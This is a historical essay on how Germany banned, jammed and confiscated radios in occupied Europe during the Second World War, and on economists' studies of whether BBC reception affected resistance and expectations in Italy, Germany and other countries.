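Germany's decree of September 1939 covered every foreign station, including those of its allies, and courts could impose the death penalty on people who spread what they had heard. Lean tracked the resulting cases through the German press. A Munich newspaper counted 225 convictions up to March 1940, 214 of which ended in a fine. In March 1941 the authorities executed Johann Wild, though newspapers later put more and more emphasis on his communism. By that autumn an ordinary German caught listening to London could expect a sentence of four to six years. Editors printed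 these cases as warnings, so they probably picked the harsher ones.

That winter the sentences became shorter again. An official in Berlin told an American correspondent that arrests had tripled by the middle of October, but courts were now giving between six months and two years. Lean thought listening had become too common to punish severely. In one town of 25,000 people, informers denounced 250 of their neighbours, and prosecutors took only eight to court, all of whom had listened in restaurants. (Ernest Thurtle's figure in Hansard, apparently for the same town, is 200.)

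The authorities also tried bluffing. In September 1941 Roland Freisler, a senior official at the Ministry of Justice, suggested telling the public that instruments could detect a radio tuned to London. Several newspapers printed the story. The BBC asked its engineers and assured listeners that no such instrument existed. In November, Germans received a small red card with their ration cards, to hang on the tuning dial as a warning. People without a radio had to keep the card too, as a reminder not to listen to people who had one.

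Similar cards appeared in Poland. They were for people who owned radios and described listening as "a crime against the safety of our race", so they were probably meant for Germans living there, though Thurtle took them as proof that the Germans had failed to stop people listening. In the Czech lands people got round the removal of the short-wave parts with a small home-made coil that they called a *churchillka*, or "little Churchill".

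Police in Norway took radios from Jews as early as May 1940, on German orders, according to Mendelsohn's *Actions Against the Jews in Norway During the War*. The chronology *August 1941* dates the general confiscation to 2 August 1941 and notes that members of Nasjonal Samling, Quisling's party, could keep their sets. The decree for Oslo, dated 10 September, is reproduced in Societies under German Occupation's *Decree on handing in radios in the Oslo and Aker police district* (2023). A press report in the Ashburton Guardian, *Unrest in Norway* (1941), predicted that the Germans would seize more than 100,000 radios. The true number was probably much higher, since Norwegians had owned about three times as many in 1938 and few Norwegians belonged to the party. Palmstrøm and Torgersen's *Preliminary Report on Germany's Crimes Against Norway* (1945), written for the Nuremberg trial, put the value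 of the confiscated sets at some 120 million kroner. On 12 October 1942 Josef Terboven, Hitler's commissioner in Norway, introduced the death penalty for illegal listening and for reading illegal newspapers, according to the chronology *October 1942*.

The Dutch kept their radios much longer. *‘Kraut Filter’*, on tweedewereldoorlog.nl, describes how they paid little attention to the ban on listening. The Germans stopped the sale of sets in December 1941, and on 13 May 1943 the head of the German security police ordered people to hand in all receivers and spare parts. *Today in Dutch WWII history* (2011) mentions exceptions for people with a special licence and for subscribers to a wired service.

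According to *Beschlagnahmung Radiogeräte*, the Germans got 840,000 of 1.2 million Dutch radios, while tweedewereldoorlog.nl's *Blessed Radio* puts the number surrendered at some 800,000. On either figure, the Dutch kept about a third. Some households handed in one set and kept another. A family diary quoted in Paul Budde History's *War Year 1943* records handing in one radio in June and hiding another in the attic of a timber store.

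In France the penalties varied, and officials seem to have enforced them unevenly, if at all. Gagliarducci and colleagues note that Italian offenders also lost their radios. Later, during the German occupation of Italy, the fascist militia called in a report for radios to be confiscated or altered to receive only one Italian station. Most Italians who owned a radio must therefore still have had one that could receive other stations.

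Denmark was the exception, because the Germans neither banned foreign stations nor confiscated sets there, according to Roslyng-Jensen's *Nationale meningsfællesskaber*, a study of how Danish diarists responded to war news. The number of registered radios rose during the occupation, from about 850,000 to 900,000. In November 1941 the Danish police asked 90 people about their listening habits, and 75 admitted listening to British radio. Of those, 54 said they wanted to hear the other side but didn't believe London more than Danish radio, and only four trusted London more. The police probably wanted arguments against a confiscation like Norway's, so it suited them to find that Danes were sceptical. People answering a policeman's questions also had good reason to play down their trust in London.

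### How jamming worked

A jammer has to reach listeners more loudly than the station it is meant to drown out. The Germans used powerful transmitters, some of them captured foreign stations, to cover a whole province or country. For towns they also seem to have used suitcase-sized machines that could run from the mains in a hotel bedroom. The usual German noise was a steady roar that broke speech into fragments. Italian engineers preferred a noise like a concertina played wildly. They once kept jamming a wavelength for two months after the BBC had left it.

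Medium wave was the easiest to jam, because a transmitter on the continent was closer to the listener than the BBC's and so louder. By the summer of 1941, Lean admits, it was becoming impossible to hear anything on medium wave. Short-wave signals come down far from the transmitter, so a jammer might be weak in nearby towns, and the BBC's short-wave programmes generally remained intelligible. Almost half of Europe's radios could receive short wave at the outbreak of war. The proportion was lower in the Netherlands, where such sets had come on the market only in 1935 or 1936, according to Crypto Museum.

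The BBC made jamming harder by broadcasting each programme on about six wavelengths at once. Local jamming required a separate jammer for each wavelength in each town, so covering ten towns would take about sixty.

Broadcasts in small languages were easy to jam because they were short. At the end of 1941 the BBC's foreign-language broadcasts averaged about 50 minutes a day for each language. Danish had started with five to ten minutes a day. The BBC announced the times and wavelengths in advance, so a German engineer could switch on a jammer just before the programme and switch it off afterwards. Jamming a daily 15-minute programme on six wavelengths would take one and a half hours of transmitter time a day in each place.

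According to Hansard, the BBC's overseas services broadcast in English around the clock, for 168 hours a week. Jamming that on six wavelengths would take 144 transmitter hours a day. The Germans would not have needed to jam all of it, because much of it was for distant parts of the Empire, but some Danes also listened to the Home Service, which was meant for Britain. Few people on the continent understood English, but one person who did could translate for the others.

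The BBC could have avoided jamming by changing its times and wavelengths every day, but its listeners would not have known when or where to find it. In 1942 it began broadcasting news in Morse code every night in French, German and English, slowly and with each word repeated, because Morse is much harder to drown out than speech. The Germans in Belgium responded by banning Morse lessons.

Jamming took a great deal of German staff and equipment. Lean guessed that it employed several thousand technicians. It also used transmitters that could have carried German programmes, and the main German home station sometimes broke off its programme for half an hour to interrupt the BBC's. The Italian government set aside 60 million lire for jamming stations in 1940. Germany at first held back from jamming the BBC because it did not want Britain to jam German broadcasts in English.

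For a determined listener, though, jamming was often only a nuisance. An Englishwoman in occupied France, listening through the noise with a French friend, gestured to him to give up. He was astonished and told her that reception was very good that day. The Germans jammed the BBC in Copenhagen from April 1941 to June 1942 and again from November, but Roslyng-Jensen thinks the effect was modest. Jammers covered only the larger towns, and many Danes fitted a frame aerial, a coil of wire wound on a frame. This aerial picks up least from the direction its flat side faces, so listeners turned that side towards the jammer. The Dutch "Kraut filter" was another home-made device against jamming.

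### Hidden radios and typed bulletins

Seizing radios cut off far more people than jamming did, but it meant the Germans had a great many houses to search. Dutch people hid radios in closets and under floorboards, or built simple ones. The Wanganui Chronicle's *Nazi Police Raids* (August 1943) reported that raids on a small part of the Dutch urban population had turned up so many hidden radios and hidden men that people seemed to be ignoring German orders altogether. The report may overstate this disobedience, since the newspaper was Allied and the police presumably raided places where they expected to find something. In Italy, groups gathered round a single radio, sometimes a home-made one.

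People without a radio could read the news instead. *London* (1941), an entry in the University of Bergen's digital archive, describes a group of illegal Norwegian papers with "London" in their names. Most were typed summaries of BBC broadcasts and usually came out daily. For the half-past-six bulletin, someone with a hidden radio would probably have taken notes during the broadcast, cut them down to the main points and typed them up. The sheet would then have passed from hand to hand under the title *London kl. 18.30*, so readers knew which bulletin it summarised. Issues of *London* survive from 8, 9 and 12 April 1943, nineteen months after the authorities in Oslo ordered people to hand in their radios.

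Duplicating machines let groups reach more people. In Bergen, one group stencilled 3,000 copies of the paper *Radioavisen* (The Radio News), as UiB's *Radioavisen* (2011) records. But the Germans could silence such a paper for all its readers at once. They arrested many of the group, and the paper soon closed. In Oslo, Viggo Aagaard founded *London-radio* after the confiscation of September 1941. At first it mostly copied the London news, and it later added poems and articles on foreign affairs. Arrests ended it in February 1944, but another group took over the printing equipment and started a new paper, UiB notes.

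People could mishear or embellish the news at each step between the radio bulletin and the news-sheet, and readers without a radio could not check it. In the Netherlands, the number of illegal news-sheets grew enormously from 1943 but never met demand.

Local news could also reach people through London. On 19 September 1944 the Germans arrested the Danish police, and there was fighting in the square outside the royal palace in Copenhagen. Valdemar Anthon, a civil servant in the city who kept a diary, learned of it from the BBC. Danish journalists had been sending such news to Stockholm, and from there it went to London by telegram.

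### What a ban did besides blocking the news

Even if people disobey a ban on listening, it can stop them talking about what they hear. Suppose eight of the ten households in a street listen to London. If they listen with the windows open, everyone knows about all eight. If they listen in secret and each confides in only one neighbour, each knows of one other. The eight households hear the same news either way, but someone who would hide a fugitive only if they thought at least five other households were sympathetic might do it in the first case and not in the second.

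The best evidence that governments cared about listening in public is what they banned first and whom they prosecuted. Vichy outlawed listening in public a year before it outlawed listening at home, and the eight people prosecuted in one German town had all listened in restaurants. There is less evidence of the effect on listeners, but Lean gives a good example, which he heard third-hand. A German told a client of a Swedish businessman that he knew many people who listened to England, "but they won't speak about it", and added that he himself had heard nothing.

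Danes could listen much more openly. Two days after the invasion in April 1940, the teachers at Askov, a residential college, organised a rota to listen to Swedish, British and Danish stations, and the principal gave the students a summary. In July 1943 the guests at a seaside boarding house listened to London together at dinner. Each guest knew that the others had heard the same news, and could see how they reacted.

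A ban alone did not produce silence, however. The Parisians whose radios the Spanish correspondent heard through open windows in October 1940 were breaking a German law that was already more than three months old. People also found ways to show what they thought without mentioning London. In the autumn of 1941 a Danzig newspaper complained that restaurant customers, who used to fall silent for the German news, now talked, laughed and clattered their plates through it. Secrecy could also help to build an organisation, since people who produced an illegal news-sheet every day had to find paper, couriers and others they could trust.

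Losing the radio also made rumours harder to check. After the Germans confiscated radios in Guernsey in November 1940, one rumour was that England itself was calling victory "uncertain", as history.gg's *18th November 1940* recounts. Islanders could not reliably check this until they got their radios back. The ban may have lowered their expectation of an Allied victory without any German announcement.

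But people could also take bans and jamming as a sign that the Germans were afraid of the news. Passengers on a Danish ferry heard about Germany's decree over the loudspeaker in September 1939, and one of them, Knud Gedde, wrote that a strange scornful sound went through the saloon. In February 1941, villagers in the Charente wrote to Radio Paris about the jamming: "The less we hear, the more we understand." A year later Anthon took the jamming in Copenhagen as a sign that the Germans were uneasy about their setbacks in Russia. King Haakon encouraged the same conclusion in a broadcast from London on 24 September 1941, telling people in Oslo who were about to lose their radios that the Germans feared the voice of truth (Haakon VII, 1941, *Før radioen blir stjålet*).

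Most of these people already disliked the Germans, so they may have found a new reason for what they believed. A listener in neutral Barcelona, who is a better witness, wrote to the BBC that when people heard there had been a lot of jamming, they gathered that things were going badly for Germany. He evidently liked the station, though, which may have biased his account.

A ban on foreign radio was fairly weak evidence that Germany was losing, because Germany imposed one on the first day of the war and kept it at the height of its success in 1940. A sudden tightening was more informative, such as the red cards that Germans received in November 1941, soon after the announcement that the Soviet Union was finished. But even a sudden tightening could have a practical reason. The Germans in the Channel Islands feared that the BBC would broadcast instructions to islanders during an Allied landing,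 and an army confident of winning the war might still want to prevent that.

Confiscating radios also displayed German power, as relaying Hitler's speeches had. The Germans ordered the Dutch to carry some 800,000 radios to collection points. This order could persuade people both that Germany was worried about the war and that disobedience was dangerous.

### Countries with radios and countries without

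There was more resistance in Norway than in Denmark after September 1941, so confiscation does not appear to have crippled it. In February 1942 Quisling's government ordered teachers to join a Nazi association. According to Palmstrøm and Torgersen, the country's 14,000 teachers held out, although the authorities had imprisoned 1,300 of them by the end of March, and the government eventually gave in. The two officials were writing for a prosecution and probably made the profession sound more united than it was. Still, teachers all over a long, thinly populated country managed to refuse together half a year after most people had lost their radios.

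Most Danish homes had a radio and no law forbade using it, but the Danes were slower to resist than the Norwegians. For a long time many of the diarists supported the Danish government while it co-operated with Germany. The two occupations were so different that this is little evidence about the effect of radio. Norway had fought for two months, its king was in London, and Quisling was trying to Nazify its schools. Denmark still had its king and, until August 1943, its own government. The comparison shows that Norwegians could organise without household radios, but not whether they would have done more with them.

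The Dutch case allows a comparison within one country, but the order of events makes it hard to isolate the effect of confiscating radios. Strikes spread across the Netherlands in April and May 1943, just before the Germans ordered people to hand in their radios. Afterwards, resistance increased and more people went into hiding. But the Germans may well have taken the radios because resistance was already growing, and their defeat at Stalingrad a few months earlier had given the Dutch another reason to take risks.

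Expectations are even harder to compare, because nobody asked the same questions in Norway and Denmark. Roslyng-Jensen found that most Danes in 1942 expected a long war and that a growing number thought the Allies would win it. Danes could listen to the BBC freely, while Germans could be imprisoned for it, but German confidence in victory also fell during the winter of 1941–42 and again after Stalingrad. Opinion shifted at about the same time in both countries, which suggests that the battles in Russia mattered more than differences in access to the BBC.

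## Measured effects of BBC radio in Italy and Germany

Economists have compared places with good and bad BBC reception within a single country, which is fairer than comparing Norway with Denmark. These studies are natural experiments, which use variation nobody arranged, such as weather, instead of random assignment. One covers Italy from 1943 to 1945, and another covers Germany in 1943 and 1944.

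### Sunspots and reprisals in Italy

Allied troops landed in Sicily in July 1943 and controlled the south of Italy by the end of September. The Germans held them between Naples and Rome until the following spring, and later between Florence and Bologna. They did not surrender until May 1945. Behind the German lines, partisans fought both the Germans and the Italian forces still loyal to Mussolini. Many of the partisans were former soldiers who were cut off from home and still armed, according to the American Economic Association's *Radio war* (2020). The partisans numbered a few thousand in the autumn of 1943 and tens of thousands a year later, but their brigades were small and had trouble working together.

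Gagliarducci and colleagues asked whether there was more resistance where people could hear the BBC better. Nobody had recorded how well each town received the BBC, so they simulated reception with software designed for the Voice of America, the American government's foreign broadcaster. For every month and municipality, the software predicted how many decibels stronger the BBC's medium-wave signal was than the background noise between 9:30 and 11:30 p.m.

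The BBC's evening signal reached Italy by bending back down from the upper air, which the sun affects. Reception was worse in months with many sunspots, dark patches that become more numerous when the sun is more active. A radio wave that bounces comes down in one region, skips the next and comes down again further on, so changes in the upper air affected reception more in some towns than in others. The BBC kept its medium-wave transmitters at the same sites, frequencies and power throughout, and could not reliably predict how well a given town would hear it.

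No monthly count of partisan attacks existed, so Gagliarducci and colleagues counted reprisals instead. Italian and German historians had compiled an atlas of more than 5,500 episodes of violence by the Germans and Italian fascists, with 23,000 victims. The researchers used the episodes that the atlas links to resistance, such as retaliations, round-ups and punitive expeditions, each of which killed at least one Italian. They studied 5,873 municipalities from ten months before the liberation of the provincial capital until one month after it. The average municipality had 0.05 of these episodes a month, or one every twenty months, and 64 per cent had none.

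A direct comparison of towns with good and bad reception would be misleading. Northern towns heard London better because they were closer to it, but most of the fighting was further south, near the front. Without any correction, better reception actually goes with fewer reprisals. Gagliarducci and colleagues corrected for this with fixed effects, which means that they compared each municipality only with itself in other months, and subtracted whatever happened to all the municipalities in the same month. In simplified form, their equation is

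episodes = *β* × signal + municipality + month + local weather + chance,

where *β* is the number of extra episodes that go with each extra decibel.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that between March and April the signal improves by 2 decibels in one group of towns and by 5 in another. Reprisals rise by 0.1 per town in the first group and by 0.19 in the second. An Allied offensive or better weather might explain why reprisals rise in both groups. But the second group's signal improves by 3 decibels more and its reprisals rise by 0.09 more, so *β* is 0.09 / 3 = 0.03.

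The real estimate was 0.029 episodes a month per decibel. The standard deviation of the signal, a measure of how widely values are spread, was 5.4 decibels. A signal improvement of that size therefore adds about 0.16 episodes a month, which is three times the average. A municipality that had suffered one reprisal every twenty months would suffer one about every five months.

The size of this effect is less certain than its direction. Part of the 5.4 decibels consists of differences between north and south and between summer and winter, which the fixed effects remove. The estimate therefore rests on smaller differences, and the threefold increase is an extrapolation. The economists also tried a model better suited to counts that are mostly zero, and found a rise of 36 per cent for each decibel. They multiplied this by 5.4 to get an increase of about twice the average. But the rises compound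 in that kind of model, so the total increase would be more than four times the average.

Checks supported the direction of the estimated effect. Gagliarducci and colleagues replaced the wartime sunspot data a thousand times with data from randomly chosen years between 1947 and 2017. Only about one in a thousand of these replacements produced an estimate as large as the real one. Better reception also had no detectable effect on violence unconnected with resistance, such as killings by retreating troops. This makes it unlikely that the Germans were more brutal in general wherever people could hear the BBC.

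### Coded messages

The BBC's Italian broadcasts grew from 15 minutes a day in 1939 to four and a quarter hours by the autumn of 1943. After the news, the announcer often read out short, seemingly meaningless sentences, such as "My beard is blond" or "The hen laid an egg". A resistance group and its contacts in the Special Operations Executive knew what each sentence meant. It might mean that an operation was going ahead, that London had cancelled it, or that a person or some documents had arrived safely. In Italy the messages also covered parachute drops of weapons, improvised airfields, sabotage targets and coming air raids. French resisters waiting for weapons listened for sentences like "Yvette likes big carrots", an example from Mediapart.

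A sentence with a privately agreed meaning is very hard for a codebreaker to decipher, and Gagliarducci and colleagues knew of no evidence that the Germans had deciphered any. A resistance group needed only an ordinary radio to receive it. But if noise drowned out the sentence, nobody collected the weapons from the field, so a few decibels could determine what a brigade was able to do the following week.

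Coded messages coordinated people differently from Granovetter's model, in which people act once they see enough others acting. A coded message told one group what to do, and other listeners could not tell what it meant. It could send a brigade into action without changing anyone's expectation of victory or beliefs about their neighbours.

### Coordination or persuasion

Gagliarducci and colleagues concluded that the BBC mainly coordinated people who were already resisting, and did much less to persuade others to join them. If broadcasts had gradually won people over, good reception in earlier months should have led to more resistance later, but reception over the previous two or four months had no detectable effect. The BBC's effect on resistance was also about two-thirds larger close to liberation, when the Allies had most use for the partisans' help. Allied bombing of railways and other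 fixed targets under German control was associated with more reprisals where reception was poor, but not where it was good. The economists think this is because London had warned the partisans to stay away.

They also compared the BBC with stations that broadcast only propaganda: EIAR (the fascist state radio) and the stations that the Allies had taken over in liberated cities. Both estimates were positive and close to the usual threshold for statistical significance, so the claim in the paper's introduction that these stations had no observable effect is a little too strong. A one standard deviation improvement in reception was associated with roughly 0.03 more reprisals a month, which is more than half the average. Their signals also varied less from month to month than the BBC's, so any effect would have been harder to detect. The Allied stations' best-known programme, *Italia Combatte*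 (Italy Fights), consisted mostly of news about the partisans, which might have shown listeners that other people were resisting.

Evidence from the postwar elections is the weakest part of the argument. Gagliarducci and colleagues found that a municipality's total exposure to the BBC between 1943 and 1945 did not predict how it voted in 1946, 1948 or 1953. They acknowledged that these were only correlations. The estimates are also extremely imprecise. Those for 1946 are compatible with each extra decibel having raised the Communist share of the vote by five percentage points or lowered it by five, so the study could easily have missed a large lasting effect on opinion.

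The timing is better evidence, though it also fits another explanation. A farmer in the hills near Bologna who heard on the evening news that the Allies had broken through and were 40 kilometres away would expect liberation within weeks, so he would be more willing to hide a partisan or block a road. A month later the news would be out of date, and having heard it would make little difference. Its effect would be immediate, brief and strongest just before liberation, like that of a coded message. Gagliarducci and colleagues count news of the Allied advance as a form of coordination. But news of the front works by changing what people expect, which an order need not do.

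If coded messages caused most of the effect, reception should have mattered much more in places where partisan brigades operated. It mattered only about 7 per cent more, at 0.030 episodes per decibel compared with 0.028. This comparison is rough, because the available maps show where brigades operated but not when, and the Germans may have punished villages some distance from a brigade's usual territory. Even so, it is some evidence against that explanation. The most direct test would have required a record of which messages London sent to which areas, which the economists did not have.

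Their method is also poorly suited to detecting persuasion. If years of broadcasts had convinced people all over Italy that Germany was losing, the fixed effects would have removed this change, because it would have happened everywhere at once. Reprisals also increased in a municipality when reception improved in neighbouring ones, perhaps because news spread by word of mouth. Even the finding about earlier months is uncertain, since its margin of error allows for a lasting effect almost half as large as the immediate one.

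Reprisals are an imperfect measure of resistance because they depend on the Germans as well as the partisans. If partisans blew up a bridge and the Germans killed nobody in return, the measure misses the attack. More reprisals could mean that partisans attacked more often or that the Germans caught them more often. The estimated increase in episodes with civilian victims was about four and a half times the average, and the increase in those with partisan victims was twice the average. Troops can massacre a village after an attack that did them little harm, so the violent German response does not confirm that the partisans were meeting their military goals, although Gagliarducci and colleagues took it that way.

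The simulated signal is also a limited measure, since it estimates how well people could have heard London and there are no figures for how many did. The inputs the economists list for the simulation do not include jamming. They also left out short wave, reasoning that only luxury Italian radios could receive it, but some partisans may have had better equipment than the average household. Random errors of this kind usually make a real effect look smaller, so they cast more doubt on the findings of no effect than on the main result.

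The main result also applies only to the year or so around liberation. When Gagliarducci and colleagues added months in which the front was far away, the estimate shrank and they could no longer distinguish it from zero. The result is therefore weak evidence of radio's effect in Norway in 1942 or France in 1941, where no Allied army was about to arrive.

### The survey in Sicily

The only figures on how many Italians listened to the BBC come from Sicily, where social scientists working for the Allied forces surveyed the public in the autumn of 1943. They found that 61 per cent of people listened to the BBC, on average 18 times a month. Only 22 per cent considered it the most credible station, while 47 per cent chose Radio Palermo, which the Allies ran from the island's old fascist studios. Another question found that 42 per cent considered EIAR and German radio the least credible. Among people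 who had listened to either, 66 per cent were interested in the music and 7 per cent in the news.

Sicilians had good reason to praise Allied radio to researchers working for the army that had just occupied their island. But that pressure applied to both Allied stations, so it doesn't explain why Radio Palermo did twice as well as the BBC. Perhaps people trusted a station that reported on events near them, or one they could hear more clearly. Sicily was already free, and the sunspot study doesn't include its municipalities, so the survey cannot show how many people in the German-held north were listening.

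### Bombs and broadcasts in Germany

Germany was not occupied. Unlike partisans near Turin, who were fighting foreign troops, Germans who resisted were helping to defeat an army in which their relatives and neighbours served. Germany also had no partisan brigades for London to direct, so any effect the BBC had there probably came from influencing what people thought.

Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2020), in *Bombs, Broadcasts and Resistance*, measured resistance with records of treason trials from 1943 and 1944. The trials took place at the People's Court, which the Nazi government had created for political crimes and staffed with judges it could rely on. The economists linked about 640 cases, with 1,944 defendants, to data on roughly a thousand towns. Some defendants had plotted to kill Hitler, while others had handed out leaflets or said that Germany would lose. Otto W., a Berlin police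 official, had allegedly written but never sent a letter asking Hitler to resign. He was sentenced to death, as were 44 per cent of the defendants whose trials ended before the war did.

The economists used court documents to date each case by when the person started resisting. This was usually months before the arrest, which reduces the risk that they were merely measuring when the police were busy. But the records cover only people the police caught. Saying that the war was lost also counted as resistance, so the number of cases partly reflects how many people said they expected defeat.

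Adena and colleagues first tested whether bombing increased resistance. Because the Allies chose their targets, big industrial cities might have had both more bombs and more opponents of Hitler. To separate the effect of bombing from such differences between cities, the economists predicted each city's bombing from the wind and its distance from London. A strong wind in any direction shortens the distance a bomber can fly and return, so on windy days the Allies tended to bomb cities closer to England. The economists then checked whether more people began to resist in months when the wind had led to more bombing. They found that doubling the tonnage of bombs raised the number of new cases of resistance by 4.8 per cent.

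They also compared towns on either side of a line 985 kilometres from the airfields in eastern England, about as far as the main American bomber, the B-17, could fly with a full load. Towns just inside the line suffered more bombing than those just outside it, and more of their inhabitants resisted. In this comparison, the estimated effect of doubling the tonnage was 12.2 per cent.

The economists gave a range of 4.8 to 19 per cent in their summary for VoxEU, an economics website. They lowered the upper figure to 12.2 per cent in a revision of April 2021. The study was still a working paper in November 2024, when Petrova (2024), one of its authors, listed a version dated March 2022 in her CV.

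The upper figure depends heavily on how many towns near the line the economists include. Two other standard rules for choosing the towns give about 20 and 23 per cent. The VoxEU article also reports that 94 per cent of the resistance took place within the B-17's range, but 85 per cent of the towns were within that range. The percentages are hard to interpret because fewer than one in a hundred towns had a new case in any given month. The study provides reasonable evidence that bombing increased resistance, but far weaker evidence of how much.

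Radio reception in Germany varied with hills and with distance from the BBC's transmitters. On its own, an improvement of one standard deviation in reception was associated with only 0.3 per cent more resistance, and even this estimate was uncertain. Radio mattered more in combination with bombing. Where reception was best, doubling the tonnage of bombs raised the number of new resistance cases by 8.3 per cent, while where it was worst, the effect was close to zero. Adena and colleagues calculated that improving reception by one standard deviation would have produced as much extra resistance as 25 per cent more bombing. This is probably their most interesting result, but it is also one of the least certain, because chance would produce an estimate this far from zero about one time in ten even if radio and bombing did not reinforce each other.

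They suspect that the combination of bombing and BBC broadcasts worked by destroying belief in victory. Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, had boasted that people could call him Meier if a single bomb fell on Berlin, and Berliners later called the air-raid sirens "Meier's trumpets". Listeners in Cologne could dismiss BBC reports that the Allies controlled the skies as enemy propaganda until they saw bombers fly over the city almost unopposed. They might then also believe the BBC's reports about the Russian front, which they could not check.

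Other explanations are possible. Bombing left people homeless and angry, and those who had lost everything may have been less afraid of punishment. People in heavily bombed cities may also have listened to London more often, which would have made good reception matter more there. Adena and colleagues said they could not be certain why the combination worked.

Bombing also seems to have affected Germans who were fighting for the regime. The study followed 352 of the most successful German fighter pilots, who shot down an average of 1.9 Allied aircraft a month. After the first raid on a pilot's home town, the average fell by about half an aircraft. The pilots also became less likely to be killed, captured or badly wounded, which suggests they were taking fewer risks. They might have lost confidence in victory, but worry about their families would explain the change just as well.

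A survey that the American military carried out in 34 German cities between March and July 1945 provides more direct evidence about expectations. Interviewers asked more than 3,700 people when they had first thought the war was lost and when they had started listening to Allied radio. About half had listened at some point. Adena and colleagues found that people who started listening to the BBC earlier had given up on victory earlier. Listeners were about nine percentage points more likely to have first thought the war was lost in the period when they started listening, with no sign of a change in the period before.

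This is consistent with the BBC having changed their minds. But the survey used periods of one or two years, so people might have lost hope first and looked for better news a few months later. The interviewers also worked for the victors, and respondents were recalling events from years earlier. Answers about when people had first wanted the war to end showed a similar pattern. Listening to London went with a change in both what people expected and what they wanted, but the survey cannot show whether the listening or the change came first.

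### Why the two studies seem to disagree

| | Italy | Germany |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who resisted | Mainly organised partisans, against an occupier | Individuals and small groups, against their own government |
| Measure of resistance | Reprisals that killed at least one person | New treason cases |
| Cause of differences in reception | Sunspots and seasons, changing every month | Hills and distance, the same every month |
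| Radio on its own | Large effect | Very small effect |
| Explanation the economists prefer | Coordination | Loss of belief in victory, when bombing confirmed the broadcasts |

The BBC had a large effect in Italy and a small one in Germany, which makes sense if it mainly served to direct fighters who already had weapons and leaders. Adena and colleagues suggest that it may also have persuaded fewer people in Italy because the country had only about a million radios in 1944, while Germany had more than 16 million in 1943.

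Some of the disagreement probably comes from the methods, because each group of economists used a method that was better at finding the kind of effect they reported. In the Italian study, reception changed from month to month, so the economists could detect a quick response to a broadcast but would have struggled to find a slow change of opinion. In Germany, a town with poor reception had it throughout the war. Comparing towns by their reception could therefore reveal differences that had built up over years, but not how people responded to what London broadcast in a particular week.

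There appears to be no comparable study of France, the Netherlands or Norway. The economics database IDEAS lists later research that cites Adena and colleagues, including papers from 2025, but none of it concerns the BBC in those countries. The sunspot method could be tried wherever historians have dated, local records of resistance. Norway would be especially suitable because most households there had their radios confiscated in the late summer of 1941. If listening at home encouraged resistance, good reception should have mattered more before the confiscation than after it.

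## What people in occupied countries expected, and what changed it

The studies of Italy and Germany mostly measured what people did. We need evidence of what people thought at the time to judge whether controlling the news changed their expectations, and collecting that evidence in an occupied country was dangerous.

### Vichy's reports on opinion

Pétain's government put unprecedented effort into propaganda and wanted to know whether it was working. Large surveys took place in France under the occupation, but none seems to have been mainly about politics, according to *Les enquêtes sociales sous Vichy* (2014). Officials instead opened people's letters and read the prefects' reports. For the occupied zone, they also used monitored telephone calls and information from the ministries.

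Their reports describe opinion there turning towards Britain from August 1940. By October most people in the occupied zone wanted Britain to win, although the Germans controlled their newspapers and the stations broadcasting from Paris. This was three months before de Laveleye suggested the letter V, and before Pétain announced his policy of collaboration on 30 October, after meeting Hitler at Montoire.

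A report of 16 October attributed the change more to growing hostility towards Germany than to love of Britain. According to the report, the change had gone furthest in Normandy and Brittany, where people welcomed British aircraft over their coasts. It also included a complaint that Parisians were discussing the British radio in public.

The officials worked for a government that had just accused Britain of treachery, so they had no reason to exaggerate Britain's popularity. People who suspected that censors would read their letters probably toned down what they wrote, which would make the reports understate the change. However, "most people" was an official's impression rather than a count.

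The reports are good evidence that German control of the media failed to make the French want a German victory. But neither the reports nor the letters to the BBC show which side people thought would win.

Later reports show that pro-British feeling could fall for reasons unrelated to Britain's chances of winning the war. On 25 November 1943 Jan Smuts, the South African prime minister and a member of the British war cabinet, said in a speech that France would no longer be a great power after the war. Pro-British feeling dipped, even though the BBC spent several days reassuring listeners.

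Laval's broadcast of June 1942 turned on the same distinction. Grémy (2012), in *Les sondages clandestins de la Résistance en France occupée*, repeats the historian Robert Aron's account that Laval had first written that he *believed* in a German victory, and that Pétain got him to say that he *wished* for one. The change made the sentence much more damaging, because a forecast can be an honest mistake but a wish shows which side someone is on. (Laval had already told the German ambassador in October 1940 that he wished for a German victory, so the word was not entirely Pétain's.)

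In private Laval was more guarded. In November 1942 he told a colleague that if the Germans lost, de Gaulle would return with 80 or 90 per cent of the French behind him, "and I will be hanged". (A firing squad shot him in 1945.)

In June and July 1939, the French polling institute IFOP asked people whether there would be war that year, and 45 per cent said yes and 34 per cent no. IFOP stopped work when the war began. Historians would disagree far less about what people expected if someone had asked them every few months from 1940 who would win. When Barioux began his secret polls in 1944, he asked what punishment Pétain deserved and how soon after the liberation to hold elections. Those questions assumed an Allied victory, so they show what his team expected but not what the public did.

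In a circular of 20 May 1944, Barioux told the Resistance leaders who received his poll results to keep them strictly secret, even though most of the results favoured the Resistance. Grémy explains that Barioux feared a bandwagon effect, in which people who learn what the majority thinks come round to it. A poll, like a broadcast, can change people's beliefs about what others think.

### What diarists thought would happen

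A diary can record what someone expected before they knew the outcome, whereas the Germans whom American interviewers questioned in 1945 already knew it. Bart van der Boom's *We leven nog* (2003) is a study of the public mood in the occupied Netherlands. Van der Boom and his students read 44 diaries, along with reports on morale by six German and Dutch organisations. He looked for ideas that the diarists shared rather than inferring the mood from how people behaved, which was sensible because someone who obeys every German order may still be sure that Germany will lose. However, the 44 diarists did not represent every part of Dutch society.

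Diaries also contain many false stories. When the Rijksinstituut voor Oorlogsdocumentatie, the Dutch state institute for war documentation, published a selection of diaries, it left the errors uncorrected. This makes the selection harder to use as a record of events but helps in studying expectations, since a false rumour may be why a diarist thought the war was nearly over.

A Dutch diary, available online from DBNL, a digital library of Dutch literature, describes 8 September 1943, the day Italy's surrender became public. The diarist was listening to a radio that a friend had built into a biscuit tin. When the announcer said that Italy had surrendered unconditionally, another listener, Wijnand, threw back his chair, jumped up to a beam and swung from it for minutes. He shouted, "Another month and the whole mess is over!" and ran downstairs to tell the others.

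By the time the diarist went outside, people were greeting each other with the news. One said liberation was near, and another that the British would be at the Brenner Pass, on the Austrian border, in a few days. The diarist walked home thinking this was "tragic optimism". He was right, because Amsterdam, Rotterdam and The Hague stayed under German occupation for another twenty months.

He wrote in the entry that he thought the war would go on, but he had learned that half the street expected to be free by the winter.

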